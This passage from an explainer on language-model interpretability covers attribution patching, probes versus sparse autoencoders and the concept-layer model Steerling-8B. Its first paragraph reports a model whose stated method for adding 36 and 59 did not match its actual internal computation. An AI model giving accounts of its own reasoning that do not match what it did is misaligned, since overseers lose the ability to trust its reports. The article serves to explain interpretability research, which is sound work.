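The same team asked the model to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation was plausible but did not match the model's own computation. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

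### Older tools on language models

SHAP and LIME remain common for text classifiers, where the output is a single probability and the texts are short. They suit chatbots less well. LIME or Kernel SHAP needs more than 500 model runs to give each word in a 500-word prompt its own weight, and a long answer has no single number to explain. Deleting words also produces broken sentences unlike the text the model was trained on.

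Gradient methods have adapted better. Patching every part of a large network takes one run per part, so a network with 1,000 attention heads needs 1,000 runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (activation in run A − activation in run B) · gradient

This is gradient × input with a baseline, applied to internal activations instead of pixels or words, and it has the same problem with saturation. Michael Hanna and colleagues reduced the problem in 2024 by averaging gradients over several points between the two runs, as Integrated Gradients does. The parts of the network they found this way reproduced its behaviour more faithfully than those found with a single gradient.

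In a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, attribution methods and a technique that learns which connections to switch off did best at finding the parts of a network responsible for a task. In a second test, of how well methods find where a network represents a particular variable, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary units.

Linear classifiers trained on activations are also still in use. Concept activation vectors used them on image networks in 2018, and researchers call them probes when they use them on language models. In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful requests. The probes did better on kinds of requests that were absent from their training data, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. But as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out, a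 probe's accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

Influence functions remain the main older tool for tracing a language model's output to its training data.

### A language model built to be read

That paper, from the company Guide Labs, applies Rudin's idea to language models. Julius Adebayo, who led the work on scrambling networks to test heatmaps, co-wrote it. The team trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose internal concepts have names from the start.

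To get the names, a program called Atlas first collected hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. It then used those concepts to label more than a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

Ordinary language models turn their final internal state into a score for each possible word. Steerling-8B has a layer just before that step that represents the state as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder. The score for a word is therefore also a sum:

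score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + contribution of the remainder

Suppose the concept "contract law" adds 1.2 to the score for "liable", the concept "cooking" subtracts 0.3 and the remainder adds 0.4, for a total of exactly 1.3. A user can also strengthen or suppress a concept and see how the text changes.

Steerling-8B's training method also deals with an old problem: hiding part of an input to measure its importance can give a model a kind of input it was not trained on, as greying out pixels does for an ordinary image network. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked words, so it was trained on many texts with words missing.

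The team trained models with and without the concept layer, varying the amount of computation by a factor of 1,000. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, and more of their output passed through the concepts. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results were within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

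These results weaken the assumption that readable language models must fall further behind as they grow, at least up to 8 billion parameters. However, the exact sum is a form of completeness and has the same limits. It doesn't guarantee that the vector named "contract law" responds only to contract law, and the remainder has no readable name. The concept layer makes up only 4% of the parameters and comes at the end of the network. It shows which concepts raised the score for "liable", but the earlier layers, which identify a text as being about contract law, are still an ordinary neural network.
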